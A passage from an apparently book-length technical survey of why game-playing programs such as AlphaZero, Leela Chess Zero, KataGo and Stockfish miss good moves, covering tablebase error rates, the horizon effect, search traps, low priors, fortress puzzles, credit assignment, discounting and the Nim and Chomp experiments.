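Chess endgames allow a much larger test, because tablebases, which are databases of perfect play, now cover every position with up to seven pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) compared Leela Chess Zero with the tablebases for three and four pieces, using the best network that one of its training runs had produced by May 2021. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

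Across 20.6 million four-piece positions, the network made 47,581 mistakes on its own and 714 with 400 search visits per move. In a master's thesis on the same work, Haque (2021) added a 1% sample of endgames with a king, queen and rook against a king and queen.

| Search | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces (one type, sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.009% | 0.231% | 1.857% |
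| 400 visits | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 800 visits | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 visits | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

These error rates are far lower than KataGo's on the Go problems, but the tablebases include every position of a given type, most of them easy, while Berlekamp and Wolfe's problems are meant to be hard. The chess results do show that search usually works in positions with few pieces.

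Without search, many of the network's errors occurred in rare kinds of position. Haque and colleagues grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate (for draws, the longest mate that a wrong move would allow) and found higher error rates in the smaller groups, even when the mate was close. With a king and queen against a king and rook, drawn positions make up only 3.4% of the total, and the network erred in 2% of them, compared with 0.15% of winning positions. Leela may have trained on too few of these rare positions, but the researchers counted positions in the tablebase, not in its training games. Search removed the errors in positions with a short mate but left some in positions with a long one.

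In one four-piece position, two king moves win and a third only draws. The network gave the drawing move the highest prior, 32.3%, and the highest value, 0.914. The better-rated winning move had a prior of 28.4% and a value of 0.850. A win is worth half a point more than a draw, but the network valued the drawing move 0.064 higher. The program needed about 12,000 visits to switch to a winning move. In Haque's five-piece sample, one search chose a winning move for its first 36 visits, then a drawing move until 80,187 visits, and a winning move after that. So in chess too, searching longer can temporarily lead to a worse move.

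Programs built differently from AlphaZero also make such errors. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, ran a similar test on Stockfish, which uses a smaller network and a minimax search. Without search, Stockfish's network made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela's. Searching 400 positions greatly reduced both programs' errors in the four sets where they tried it. They set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, so the figures do not describe it at full strength.

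Some of Stockfish's mistakes had a clear pattern. With a king, queen and rook against a king and a pawn, White could capture the pawn at once, as most human players would, in 87% of the positions that the network misplayed, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly.

Game-playing programs made similar errors long before AlphaZero. In Awari, an African board game, players sow 48 stones around twelve pits and try to capture more than half of them. Romein and Bal (2002), in *Awari Is Solved*, computed perfect play for all 889 billion reachable positions and then checked eight games between two world-class programs, Marvin and Softwari. The programs made the right move only 82% and 87% of the time. Marvin made 13 wrong moves in the last game and still won it.

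Romein and Bal used a stricter standard than the chess studies, counting as an error any move that led to fewer captures than possible. The average loss was about a quarter of a stone per move, which they estimate would add up to a 27–21 defeat against their database. Matches between the programs could not have shown how far both were from perfect play, because both made errors of the same size.

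### When the error is larger than the gap

Many of these mistakes come from random error in the program's estimates of move values. If the true values of two moves differ by g, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the program ranks the moves correctly with probability Φ(g / (σ√2)), where Φ is the same bell-curve function as before.

| Value gap divided by typical error | Chance of ranking two moves correctly |
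|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 98% |

When the difference in value between two moves is a tenth of the program's error in estimating those values, the program does little better than chance at picking the better move. With ten candidate moves this close in value, its chance of picking the best one is close to one in ten.

An error that affects both moves equally cancels in the comparison, so a program can misjudge a whole position and still find the best move. A bias towards one kind of move is worse than random error. If the program overrates captures by b compared with moves in corridors, and the random error in the difference has standard deviation s, the chance that it ranks a corridor move above a capture that is slightly worse, by g, is Φ((g − b) / s). When b is greater than g, this chance is below one half, and more search lowers it further if it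 reduces s but leaves b unchanged. This could explain why a longer search sometimes made KataGo worse, but Husna and Müller did not measure such a bias.

In the Go problems, the gap is small only in points, since one move wins and another loses. A network's estimates can make the two moves look nearly equal. Suppose a network values corridors by their average gains, and its estimate of the final margin has a standard deviation of 2 points. The two longest corridors in the earlier table differ by 1/16 of a point. In an even game, that difference changes the estimated chance of winning by only 1.2 percentage points, even though the choice may decide the game. The solver avoids this problem because it uses the exact value of every corridor.

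### The action gap in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used it to explain why systems often perform almost optimally even though their value estimates are still far from correct. Errors in the estimates affect performance only if they change which action ranks first.

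For a choice between two actions, the theory assumes that close decisions are rare:

P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ c × t^ζ

Here c is a constant, and a larger ζ means fewer situations with a very small gap. Let ε be the largest error in any estimated action value. A system that always takes the action with the highest estimate then loses, on average, no more than a constant times:

ε^(1 + ζ)

The system can choose wrongly only if the gap is at most 2ε, since each of the two estimates can be off by up to ε. Such situations have a probability of at most c × (2ε)^ζ, and a mistake in one loses at most 2ε of value. Multiplying these gives a bound on the expected loss proportional to ε^(1 + ζ). The full result also has to account for later decisions, which affects the constant. Halving the error halves the bound if ζ is 0 and cuts it to a quarter if ζ is 1.

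Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, tried to widen the gap itself. The usual update, TQ(x, a), sets the value of action a in situation x to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. One of their alternatives subtracts a penalty from every action that currently looks inferior:

TQ(x, a) − α × [max Q(x, b) − Q(x, a)]

The maximum is over all actions b, and 0 ≤ α < 1. If learning is exact, the best action stays the same and every gap becomes 1 / (1 − α) times as large. With α at 0.9, gaps grow tenfold, so an estimation error of a given size is less likely to reverse the order of two actions.

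Neither result shows how well tree search will rank moves. Farahmand's bound applies to a system that picks the move with the highest value from a fixed set of estimates, whereas a tree search produces new estimates in each position and plays the move with the most visits. The bound is also an average over situations, but an opponent can steer the game towards situations where the program does badly. The alternative update does not transfer directly to AlphaZero because AlphaZero's value network learns from final game results rather than from the estimated value of the next position.

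The Go problems show another limit. If only the result counts, a winning move and a losing move differ by 2 on the scale from −1 to +1, so no decision is close. Any program whose errors stayed below 1 would always choose correctly. In C.3, however, KataGo's estimate for K1 was about −0.36 when the true value is +1, an error of 1.36. A theory that small errors do little harm does not apply to an error of that size.

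### How often such positions arise

One objection is that these puzzles are artificial, since Berlekamp and Wolfe composed them so that half a point would decide the game and the local fights would be independent. Müller and Gasser say that many real endgames do not suit exact analysis, because the regions are too large or a ko is left. The original and modified problems also require unusual komi. One uses −0.5, and under the KataGo training settings described earlier, only about one game in 90 would have had a komi that low. Part of KataGo's failure may come from the unfamiliar komi rather than from the corridors.

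The artificial-looking walls probably did not cause the mistakes, because the strong network did slightly better on the modified problems, which have extra safe stones, than on the originals. The preference for a small capture over a better corridor move could also arise in an ordinary game, since it does not depend on the rest of the board being a puzzle.

Berlekamp once set up a plausible endgame of this kind, beat a Japanese champion from it, then swapped colours and won again. Husna cites this demonstration of Berlekamp's theory as a reason for choosing the problems. It shows that a top professional could misplay such a position, but not how often such positions come up, because Berlekamp chose this one.

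An error like KataGo's can change the result of a real game only if the score is within a point or so near the end, several remaining moves have almost the same value, and the opponent plays the rest well enough to benefit. That combination is probably uncommon when KataGo plays humans, who are usually far behind by then. Such errors matter more to the many players who use KataGo to review their own close games, where a recommended endgame move can be a point worse than the one they played.

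## Benefits that lie beyond the search

In the endgames that KataGo misplayed, the competing moves were close in local value. A program can also miss a move that is far better than the rest when the benefit comes too late for its search to reach.

### The horizon effect

The best chess programs of the early 1970s looked about five single moves ahead, then scored each resulting position with a fixed formula. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, traced a class of unpredictable errors to this cut-off and called the problem the horizon effect. Berliner (1974) wrote in *Chess as Problem Solving* that for such a program, "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist". Programs already had a partial remedy, quiescence search, which continues past the cut-off but usually follows only captures. Berliner argued that any program combining a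 maximum depth with quiescence search still makes these errors. He distinguished a negative and a positive form of the horizon effect.

In the negative form, the program delays a loss until it lies beyond the search. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) retells an example from Berliner's thesis. White has a bishop on a4 that Black's pawns are bound to win. A program looking three single moves ahead first tries retreating the bishop to b3. Black attacks it with a pawn on c4, the bishop takes that pawn, and the quiescence search shows Black recapturing. So the program advances a pawn to e5 instead. Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats to b3, which ends the three-move search. Black can still trap the bishop by playing the pawn to c4, but that move is not a capture, so the quiescence search ignores it. The program therefore calculates that it has given up a pawn to save a bishop.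 On the next turn the bishop is still threatened, so the program gives up a rook for a lesser piece for the same reason, and then loses the bishop anyway.

In the positive form, the program takes a small gain because the larger gain from waiting lies beyond its search depth. Suppose White has a king on d3, a bishop on d1 and a pawn on g3, and Black has a king on h6, a knight on a1 and a pawn on g4. The knight can move only to b3 or c2, and the bishop guards both squares. White's king can walk to c3 and b2 and take the knight on the fifth single move, counting both sides' moves, and Black cannot prevent it. A program that looks three single moves ahead finds no gain in the king walk, because Black's king can reach g5 in the meantime and defend the pawn. It does find that the bishop can take the pawn at once, so it plays that move, and the knight escapes through b3.

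Berliner wanted a search with no fixed depth that would stop once the position had settled. His program CAPS-II regularly looked ten single moves ahead, but it played poorly by the standards of the time. Faster computers and better search methods solved most of the practical problem instead. Friedel describes a position in which Black wins by giving up a doomed rook. Many early programs threw away four pawns to postpone losing the rook, and drew. In 2020, a chess engine running in a web browser won from this position with a thousandth of a second per move.

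### Search traps

Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed depth. It searches promising lines deeply, and with unlimited visits its averages converge on the correct values. But *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) cites a result by Coquelin and Munos that, in the worst case, the time to converge grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) asked why sampling-based planning worked so well in Go and so badly in chess. They pointed to "search traps", positions in which a player's last move has given the opponent a short forced win. A trap's level, k, is the depth of that forced win, so a minimax search of depth k + 1 from the position before the move always finds it. Traps are rare or impossible in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board,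 but a chess game can end abruptly in checkmate. In a sample of 200 grandmaster games, they found that about 12% of the positions reached after 47 single moves had a move leading to a trap of level 5 or below.

They then let a Monte Carlo tree search examine as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap. The table gives its estimates in one chess position for each level, on the scale from −1 to +1. The correct value of every trap move is −1.

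| Trap level | Estimate for the move the search preferred | Estimate for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, the search rated a lost position almost the same as the one it preferred. The researchers then started the search inside the trap, so that every pass went through it, and allowed ten times as many positions as minimax needed. The estimate for the level-3 trap quickly fell to −1, but the estimate for the level-5 trap stayed above −0.15, and the search found the level-7 trap only in some runs. Too few visits therefore did not explain the problem. The search was also deep enough, since it spent nearly 70% of its time in the level-5 trap on positions deeper than the forced win.

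Averaging is part of the cause. Suppose a move has an average value of 0.5 after 10,000 visits, a rival move has an average of 0.3, and the search then finds a reply that refutes the first move. Even if every later visit returns −1, the first move's average takes about 1,540 more visits to fall below 0.3. A minimax search would drop the move at once. A real refutation usually needs several exact moves, and the search has to make the same correction at each one. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, found that the time to convergence grows exponentially with the depth of these critical choices.

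Both papers studied programs without neural networks, which estimated a position mainly by playing random moves to the end of the game. Ramanujan and colleagues also tried using the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess instead, but even with 50,000 passes the search was only about as strong as minimax looking two single moves ahead. AlphaZero's much better network made this kind of search work in chess. But averaging can also hide a win that depends on exact follow-up moves, because the average includes lines in which the winning side goes wrong. This may be why Leela Chess Zero missed the mate in five described earlier, since its search had ample opportunity to try the first move.

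Less extreme cases are common. Ramanujan and colleagues define a soft trap as a move that allows the opponent a large advantage rather than a forced win. They looked for positions where minimax searches of depth 2 and depth 8 gave very different values for the best move. By this measure, 52% of 50 grandmaster games contained at least one soft trap.

### Moves that the search does not try

In programs like AlphaZero, a low prior also delays a move's first visit. The search doesn't try the move until its exploration bonus, which is proportional to the prior, makes up for its lower estimated value.

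Suppose the right move has a prior of 0.1% and its initial estimate is 0.2 below that of a rival with a prior of 0.9. Assume that the exploration constant is 1.5, that all N visits so far have gone to the rival, and that the estimates do not change. The right move gets its first visit when:

1.5 × 0.001 × √N > 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.9 × √N / (1 + N)

This happens after about 19,500 visits. The same calculation for other priors and estimates gives these waits:

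| Prior of the right move | Same estimate as the rival | 0.1 lower | 0.2 lower | 0.4 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 1% | 90 | 180 | 330 | 880 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 6,100 | 19,500 | 73,000 |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 460,000 | 1.8 million | 7.1 million |

For moves with very low priors, the wait grows roughly with the square of the ratio of the gap to the prior. A hundred times more search therefore reaches moves with priors only about ten times lower.

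The first visit to a move rarely reveals a delayed benefit, because it evaluates only the position right after the move. If that evaluation is also 0.2 below the rival move's, the search makes its second visit to the move after about 75,000 total visits and its hundredth after about 178 million.

The initial estimate depends on the program. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of AlphaZero in which every unvisited move starts at 0, the value of a draw. A gap of 0.2 then means that the rival move is worth 0.2, a 60% chance of winning if there are no draws. The higher the program rates its position, the longer it takes to try an unvisited move. When it rates its position below 0, unvisited moves have higher estimates than the ones it has examined, so it tries them early. AlphaZero's exploration constant grows slowly during a search, which shortens the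 longest delays somewhat.

The search applies the same selection rule at every position in the tree, including those where the opponent is to move. A refutation with a prior of 1% might need 330 visits to the position where it occurs, but a position several moves deep may get only a handful. The search then never tries the reply that would have lowered the earlier move's average value. AlphaZero's discount factor in chess is 1, so a distant win counts in full and discounting does not explain the missed moves.

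### Lee Sedol's move 78

Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo came in the fourth game of their match, after he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre on move 78. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's prior probability for that move was about one in 10,000. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was about 70% at that point and dropped sharply only around move 87.

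The low prior AlphaGo gave move 78, the usual explanation for its loss, may explain why it had not prepared for the wedge, but not why it answered badly. Once the move was played, AlphaGo searched from the new position, where that prior no longer mattered. It still chose a poor reply, and its estimate took about eight more moves to reflect the damage. An error in the value network's evaluation or a refutation hidden by averaging would fit this better.

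It is also doubtful that the prior was wrong. AlphaGo's policy network had learned from human games, so the prior was closer to a forecast of what a human would play than to a rating of the move. Professionals who later analysed the game with stronger programs have generally concluded that the wedge does not work against the best reply. If so, move 78 was a good practical choice in a bad position, and AlphaGo erred in how it responded. Like Leela's missed mate, the move is only a possible example of a blind spot.

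A low prior does not always keep a program from finding a move. In the second game AlphaGo itself played the famous move 37, for which DeepMind also reported a probability of about one in 10,000. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, quote David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalling that Go players suspected the operator of a mistake. Players learn to make this kind of move on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Under the simplified rule above, a move with that prior gets a visit after about 9,000 others if its initial estimate is as high as its rival's, but only after 1.8 million if the estimate is 0.2 lower. (AlphaGo's search differed in some details.)

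### Fortresses and the Penrose positions

In a chess fortress, the weaker side blocks every way in, so the stronger side cannot use its extra pieces and the game is a draw. The physicist Roger Penrose proposed an extreme case in which Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against a king and four pawns. The pawns lock in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White draws by keeping the king on light ones. A human can work this out from the structure, but a program that does not recognise it has to search until the rules end the game. The 50-move rule allows a draw only after 100 single moves without a capture or pawn move.

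Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 such positions, called the Penrose set, including many variations on two by Penrose. They counted an answer as correct if the program's estimate after searching was close to the true result. They also assembled a Challenge set of 15 puzzles, most of which require a sequence of exact moves. A version of AlphaZero with shorter training and a million visits per position solved 3.64% of the Penrose set and 11.76% of the Challenge set. In the original Penrose position, its value network predicted a win for White, but its search predicted a loss.

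Fully trained versions did much better, so the lowest figures don't reflect AlphaZero at its best. The table compares these versions on the same two sets and on two larger collections of difficult puzzles.

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero, 1 million visits | AlphaZero, 100 million visits | Stockfish 15, 20 minutes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | 40.9% | 45.3% | 56.6% |
| Challenge | 28.9% | 30.0% | 51.3% |
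| Hard Talkchess | 32.4% | 66.0% | 87.6% |
| Lichess | 85.5% | 93.7% | 99.9% |

A hundredfold increase in search doubled the score on the Hard Talkchess puzzles, although the lower figure varied a lot between runs. It added about four percentage points on the Penrose set and one on the Challenge set. Most of the errors on those two sets are therefore not ones that a somewhat longer search would correct. (Stockfish's near-perfect Lichess score means little, because the people who built that set used Stockfish to verify the solutions.)

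To find the cause, Zahavy and colleagues retrained the weaker AlphaZero, starting half of its self-play games from the puzzle positions without giving it the solutions. Its score rose to 96.23% on the Penrose set and 76.47% on the Challenge set. Adding positions from the middle of the Challenge solutions and more random moves in training raised the Challenge score to 94.11%. The network can therefore learn to judge these positions, but ordinary self-play almost never produces them.

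AlphaZero apparently learned particular blockades rather than the general idea of a fortress. After training on some of the Penrose set, it solved 88.24% of the held-out positions, many of which were variations on positions it had practised. When the researchers held out the famous Penrose position with all its variations and trained AlphaZero on the rest of the set, it solved only 11.76% of the held-out positions.

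These errors are systematic and persist even after a very long search, so the term "blind spot" fits them better than it fits move 78. They may matter little in ordinary play, since people composed many of the positions to confuse computers, and some contain far more bishops than a real game would produce. But fortresses do occur in real games, and the Challenge set includes one that a player built by sacrificing a rook.

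Zahavy and colleagues also describe an earlier study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who tested versions of Leela Chess Zero on fortresses, using searches of a million visits. In many cases the program missed the right move because it had not explored it enough, and considering several of its top moves instead of one improved the results. In others it found the move but misjudged the position, a problem that more exploration cannot fix.

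### A team of different players

A kind of position missing from one program's training might appear in the training of another that plays differently. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten players that share one network, with an extra input that identifies the player. Player 0 learns only to win. The other nine are also rewarded for reaching positions that their teammates do not, so they tend to choose different openings and pawn structures. The team plays as many training games in total as a single AlphaZero.

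Each player runs its own search on a puzzle. A selection rule then uses the search results, but not the solution, to pick one player. The last column below counts a puzzle as solved if any of the ten players found the answer, so it is an upper limit for any selection rule. All figures are for 100 million visits per player.

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team with selection rule | Any of the ten |
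|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Challenge | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |
| Hard Talkchess | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Lichess | 93.7% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% |

The team does better than AlphaZero on every set, but for different reasons. On the Penrose and Challenge sets, player 0 accounts for the whole gain, perhaps because it trained against more varied opponents. Choosing among the ten players added nothing there, even though some of the others had solved puzzles that player 0 missed. On Hard Talkchess, choosing among them added nine percentage points. The selection rule relies on the players' estimates, which are least reliable in positions the program handles poorly.

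The comparison also gives the team more computing time, since ten players use ten times the search of one. Extra search does not fully explain the team's advantage, because in a separate test on the Lichess set, different players together solved more puzzles than the best player did with the same number of repeated searches. Almost half of the Penrose set went unsolved by all ten players.

### What more search and better networks have fixed

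By 2026 the crude horizon errors of Berliner's time are no longer a practical problem in chess. The tablebase tests showed that search also corrects most of the mistakes networks make in small endgames, and longer training helped AlphaZero even on positions unlike those in its games. Special-purpose code can also help. Crystal, a version of Stockfish that detects fortresses, solved 54.5% of the Penrose set with two minutes per move, against 42.3% for Stockfish 15. With 20 minutes, its lead shrank to about two percentage points. These results are for programs from 2023 or earlier, and current engines may score higher.

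Positions where the networks give the search no useful guidance remain difficult. An attack on KataGo that uses encircled groups still works when KataGo uses 10 million visits per move. Zhou and Riis found that AlphaZero-style programs became proficient at Nim only with fewer than ten heaps. They had expected the method to handle more than 50. On larger boards, the policy network often gave no useful guidance and the value network did no better than guessing. Searching further does not help unless the search reaches the end of the game, because the estimates before that point are equally unreliable. Hiding a single heap in Nim can remove all the information about the result, whereas part of a chess or Go board usually gives some indication of who is winning.

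## Delayed results in training

Delayed results cause the horizon effect during search, but they can also cause errors earlier, in training. If a result comes long after the move that produced it, the network may never learn to connect the two, and its priors and values are then wrong before any search begins.

### Credit assignment

A Go game lasts about 150 moves and ends in a single result. The credit assignment problem, which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described in 1961, is to determine which of those moves led to that result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as estimating from experience how much an action influences an outcome. In the survey's example, an agent (a system that learns by acting) makes several choices in a row, but only the first determines whether it receives a reward of 1 or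 0. The later choices deserve no credit, although they also come before the reward.

A common measure of credit is the advantage, which is the expected result after an action minus the expected result before it. If the agent in the example chooses at random, its expected result at the start is 0.5. The right first choice raises this to 1, so its advantage is 0.5. The wrong one has an advantage of −0.5, and every later choice has an advantage of 0.

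Programs learn these expectations in two main ways. One, used by AlphaZero, is to average final results over many games. In the example, the starting position would get an average label of 0.5, and the position after the right first choice would get 1. The other, temporal-difference learning, moves the estimated value of each position towards the next reward plus the estimated value of the next position. A late reward affects the estimates for early positions only after the estimates in between have changed.

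Averaging game results is a slow way to detect a small benefit. Suppose one move wins 51% of games from a position and another wins 50%. Each game gives only a win or a loss, so a program needs about 20,000 games with each move before the difference reaches two standard errors. A difference of ten percentage points takes only 200 games with each move, and a difference of a tenth of a point takes 2 million. A neural network normally needs far fewer games from any one position because it also learns from similar positions, but this doesn't help when positions that look similar have unrelated values.

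### Discounting

Many reinforcement learning systems deliberately give late rewards less weight. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay, so the total they try to maximise is:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives after 300 steps is worth 10 × 0.99³⁰⁰ now, or about 0.49. An agent choosing between this reward and an immediate reward of 1 will take the immediate one.

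| Discount factor | Present value of 10 after 300 steps | Longest delay at which 10 is worth more than 1 now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 229 steps |
| 0.995 | 2.2 | 459 steps |
| 0.999 | 7.4 | 2,301 steps |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |

Taking the smaller reward is the correct choice under the discounted objective, so it is not a blind spot. If the designers wanted the largest total reward, the error is in the objective, as it is with slack moves.

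Designers accept this because discounting makes learning easier. As Pignatelli and colleagues explain, when a system updates every value from the values that follow, each exact round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor, γ. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes at most 22 rounds when γ is 0.9, but could take 230 when γ is 0.99. An agent that gives more weight to the distant future may need much more training.

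AlphaZero-style programs for board games, including Zhou and Riis's Nim program, normally do not discount future rewards, so discounting does not explain their blind spots for moves with delayed benefits.

A late result can still be a poor guide to an early position because the players make mistakes in between. Suppose each move has a 1% chance of being a mistake that changes who is winning. If wins are labelled 1 and losses −1, a truly won position with n moves remaining has an average label of 0.98ⁿ. This is 0.55 with 30 moves left, 0.13 with 100 and 0.02 with 200. The average label shrinks at the same rate as a reward under a discount factor of 0.98. Unlike a fixed discount, this effect weakens as the program makes fewer mistakes.

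### OpenAI Five

In April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. A typical game lasts 45 minutes, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). The program acted every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times per game.

Berner and colleagues express the discount factor as a horizon in game time:

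H = 0.133 seconds / (1 − γ)

One agent was first trained with a horizon of 180 seconds (a discount factor of about 0.9993). At that setting, a reward ten minutes away counts for about 4% of its full value, and a reward at the end of a 45-minute game counts for less than a millionth at the start.

They then continued training copies of this agent with different horizons, including one that stayed at 180 seconds. Longer horizons raised the win rate against the original agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank at the longer settings. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives OpenAI Five's discount factor as 1 − 1/6,300, a horizon of about 14 minutes. A reward ten minutes away counts for 49% of its full value. With this setting, the program gave more weight to winning and destroying the enemy's towers than to short-term gains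 such as kills.

Berner and colleagues conclude that their training could assign credit accurately over those longer periods. The result shows that the 180-second horizon had limited the agent's performance. But the agent also received rewards for events such as collecting resources, so it did not have to learn from the outcome of the game alone. The experiment also does not show that a long horizon would have worked from the start of training, because it began with a skilled agent. The researchers did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead.

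The training procedure adjusted the network's memory using only 16 steps at a time, or 2.1 seconds of play. To learn that an action would lead to a reward minutes later, the program had to rely on its value estimates, which let it credit the action for reaching a more promising position long before the reward arrived.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

DeepMind's DQN program, published in 2013 and extended in 2015, learned to play Atari video games from screen images. Scores varied greatly between games. To use the same training settings for all of them, the developers clipped the rewards, counting every gain as 1 and every loss as −1.

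Reward clipping gave DQN the same reward for small and large gains. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and the first ghost 200, but DQN received a reward of 1 for either. Giving up two pellets to catch the ghost therefore gains 180 points in the game but lowers the total clipped reward by 1. Clipping can thus make a much better move have a lower value than the alternative, even when the reward is immediate.

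Clipping and OpenAI Five's settings are no longer current practice. Leading Atari agents stopped clipping within a few years. Some instead rescaled each game's values by their average and spread. Others used a function close to a square root, which turns values of 1, 10 and 100 into about 0.4, 2.3 and 9.1, so larger gains still count for more but don't dominate training. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 replaced the single discount factor with several and chose among them as it learned. Developers who train language models on final outcomes often use no discount.

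### Nim

Nim has no discounting or clipping, and its only reward is for taking the last counter. Perfect play follows a simple rule. The player to move writes each heap's size in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, that player is losing. Otherwise, any move that makes every count even is a winning move.

Here is the rule applied to heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
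|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine. That leaves two, and the counts become 0, 2, 2 and 4. Taking eight leaves one counter in the heap and loses.

Zhou and Riis's policy network assigned a prior of 97.4% to taking eight, the losing move. Their value network correctly rated the resulting position as almost certainly lost, but the search failed to find the winning move. Going by the percentages they report, the search visited that move once in the first 65,536 passes and about nine times in 4.2 million.

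The network did worse as Zhou and Riis added heaps, even though the games remained short.

| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Average length of a random game | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 10 moves | about 90% |
| The same plus 11 | 46,080 | 13 moves | just over 60% |
| The same plus 11 and 13 | 645,120 | 16 moves | about 50% |

With seven heaps, the policy network was also hardly better than chance at picking the winning move. The program found none of the starting position's three winning moves in more than 4 million passes.

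The value network's 90% accuracy in the five-heap game is weak evidence that it had learned the rule. Exactly 384 of the game's 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move, so a network that labelled every position as won would also be right 90% of the time. Zhou and Riis do not describe any correction for this. The failure with seven heaps is clearer, because the network's values at the start of that game were close to zero for every move.

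### Chomp

In Chomp, two players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it, along with every remaining square that is neither above it nor to its left. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. As in Nim, there are no draws, and a solver can find the winning moves on boards of moderate size. But nobody knows a simple rule for winning on rectangular boards in general.

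Kong and colleagues trained a plain AlphaZero-style program on two rectangular boards and checked 60 complete games on each. When a winning move existed, the program found one in 487 of 800 positions (60.9%) on the 9×10 board and 484 of 1,021 (47.4%) on the 10×11 board. Its first move was wrong in all 120 games. In a small sample of positions reached by random moves, it was right in 17 of 34 on the 9×10 board and 14 of 35 on the 10×11 board.

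The same kind of program did much better on square boards. In the 9×9 and 10×10 games that Kong and colleagues print in full, it made the winning move whenever one existed. Square boards have an easy strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. After that first move, the game is equivalent to Nim with two equal heaps.

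To give the program more information on each move, Kong and colleagues added a third term to the training loss:

policy loss + value loss + λ × solver loss

The solver supplies the best moves in positions from the program's own games. The solver loss increases as the policy network gives those moves less probability, and λ sets the weight of this loss. The network therefore gets direct feedback on a move instead of learning its merit from the final result. Self-play, the search and the training labels for the value network stay the same.

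| Game | Matches the solver, plain program | Matches the solver, with extra signal | Games without a mistake, with extra signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% | 60 of 60 |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |

The plain program made at least one mistake in every game it completed on these boards. In Connect Four, the extra signal delayed the first mistake by about four moves on average but never prevented it.

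Despite its perfect score on 10×11, the program found a winning move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves on that board. It may have learned the positions that come up in its own games without learning a method that works elsewhere. The reverse happened on 9×10, where it was correct in all 34 random positions but made mistakes in 26 of the 60 full games. These samples are small, and the method requires a solver that can already compute the answer, so it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

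Kong and colleagues also tried giving the network the three most recent positions instead of only the current one, but this did not help. The program matched the solver 48.3% of the time on 9×10 and 46.3% on 10×11.

### Delay or a function that is hard to learn?

The length of the delay explains little by itself. Random seven-heap Nim games last about 16 moves, while AlphaZero learned Go from games roughly ten times as long. In Chomp, the printed games lasted 18 and 20 moves on square boards and 23 on each rectangular board. That small difference can hardly explain why play was perfect on the square boards but began with a wrong move on the rectangular ones.

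Zhou and Riis argue that the obstacle is parity, whether a count is odd or even. Two positions can differ by a single counter and have opposite results, so the network has to learn almost every case separately.

One test of the effect of delayed results used a partisan version of Nim, in which each player owns some of the heaps and may take counters only from those. A player with no counters left on their turn loses, so the best strategy is to take one counter at a time. The program learned this within ten training iterations, even though the result still came only at the end of the game. With best play from the starting position, the game lasts 21 moves, longer than a typical random game of ordinary Nim.

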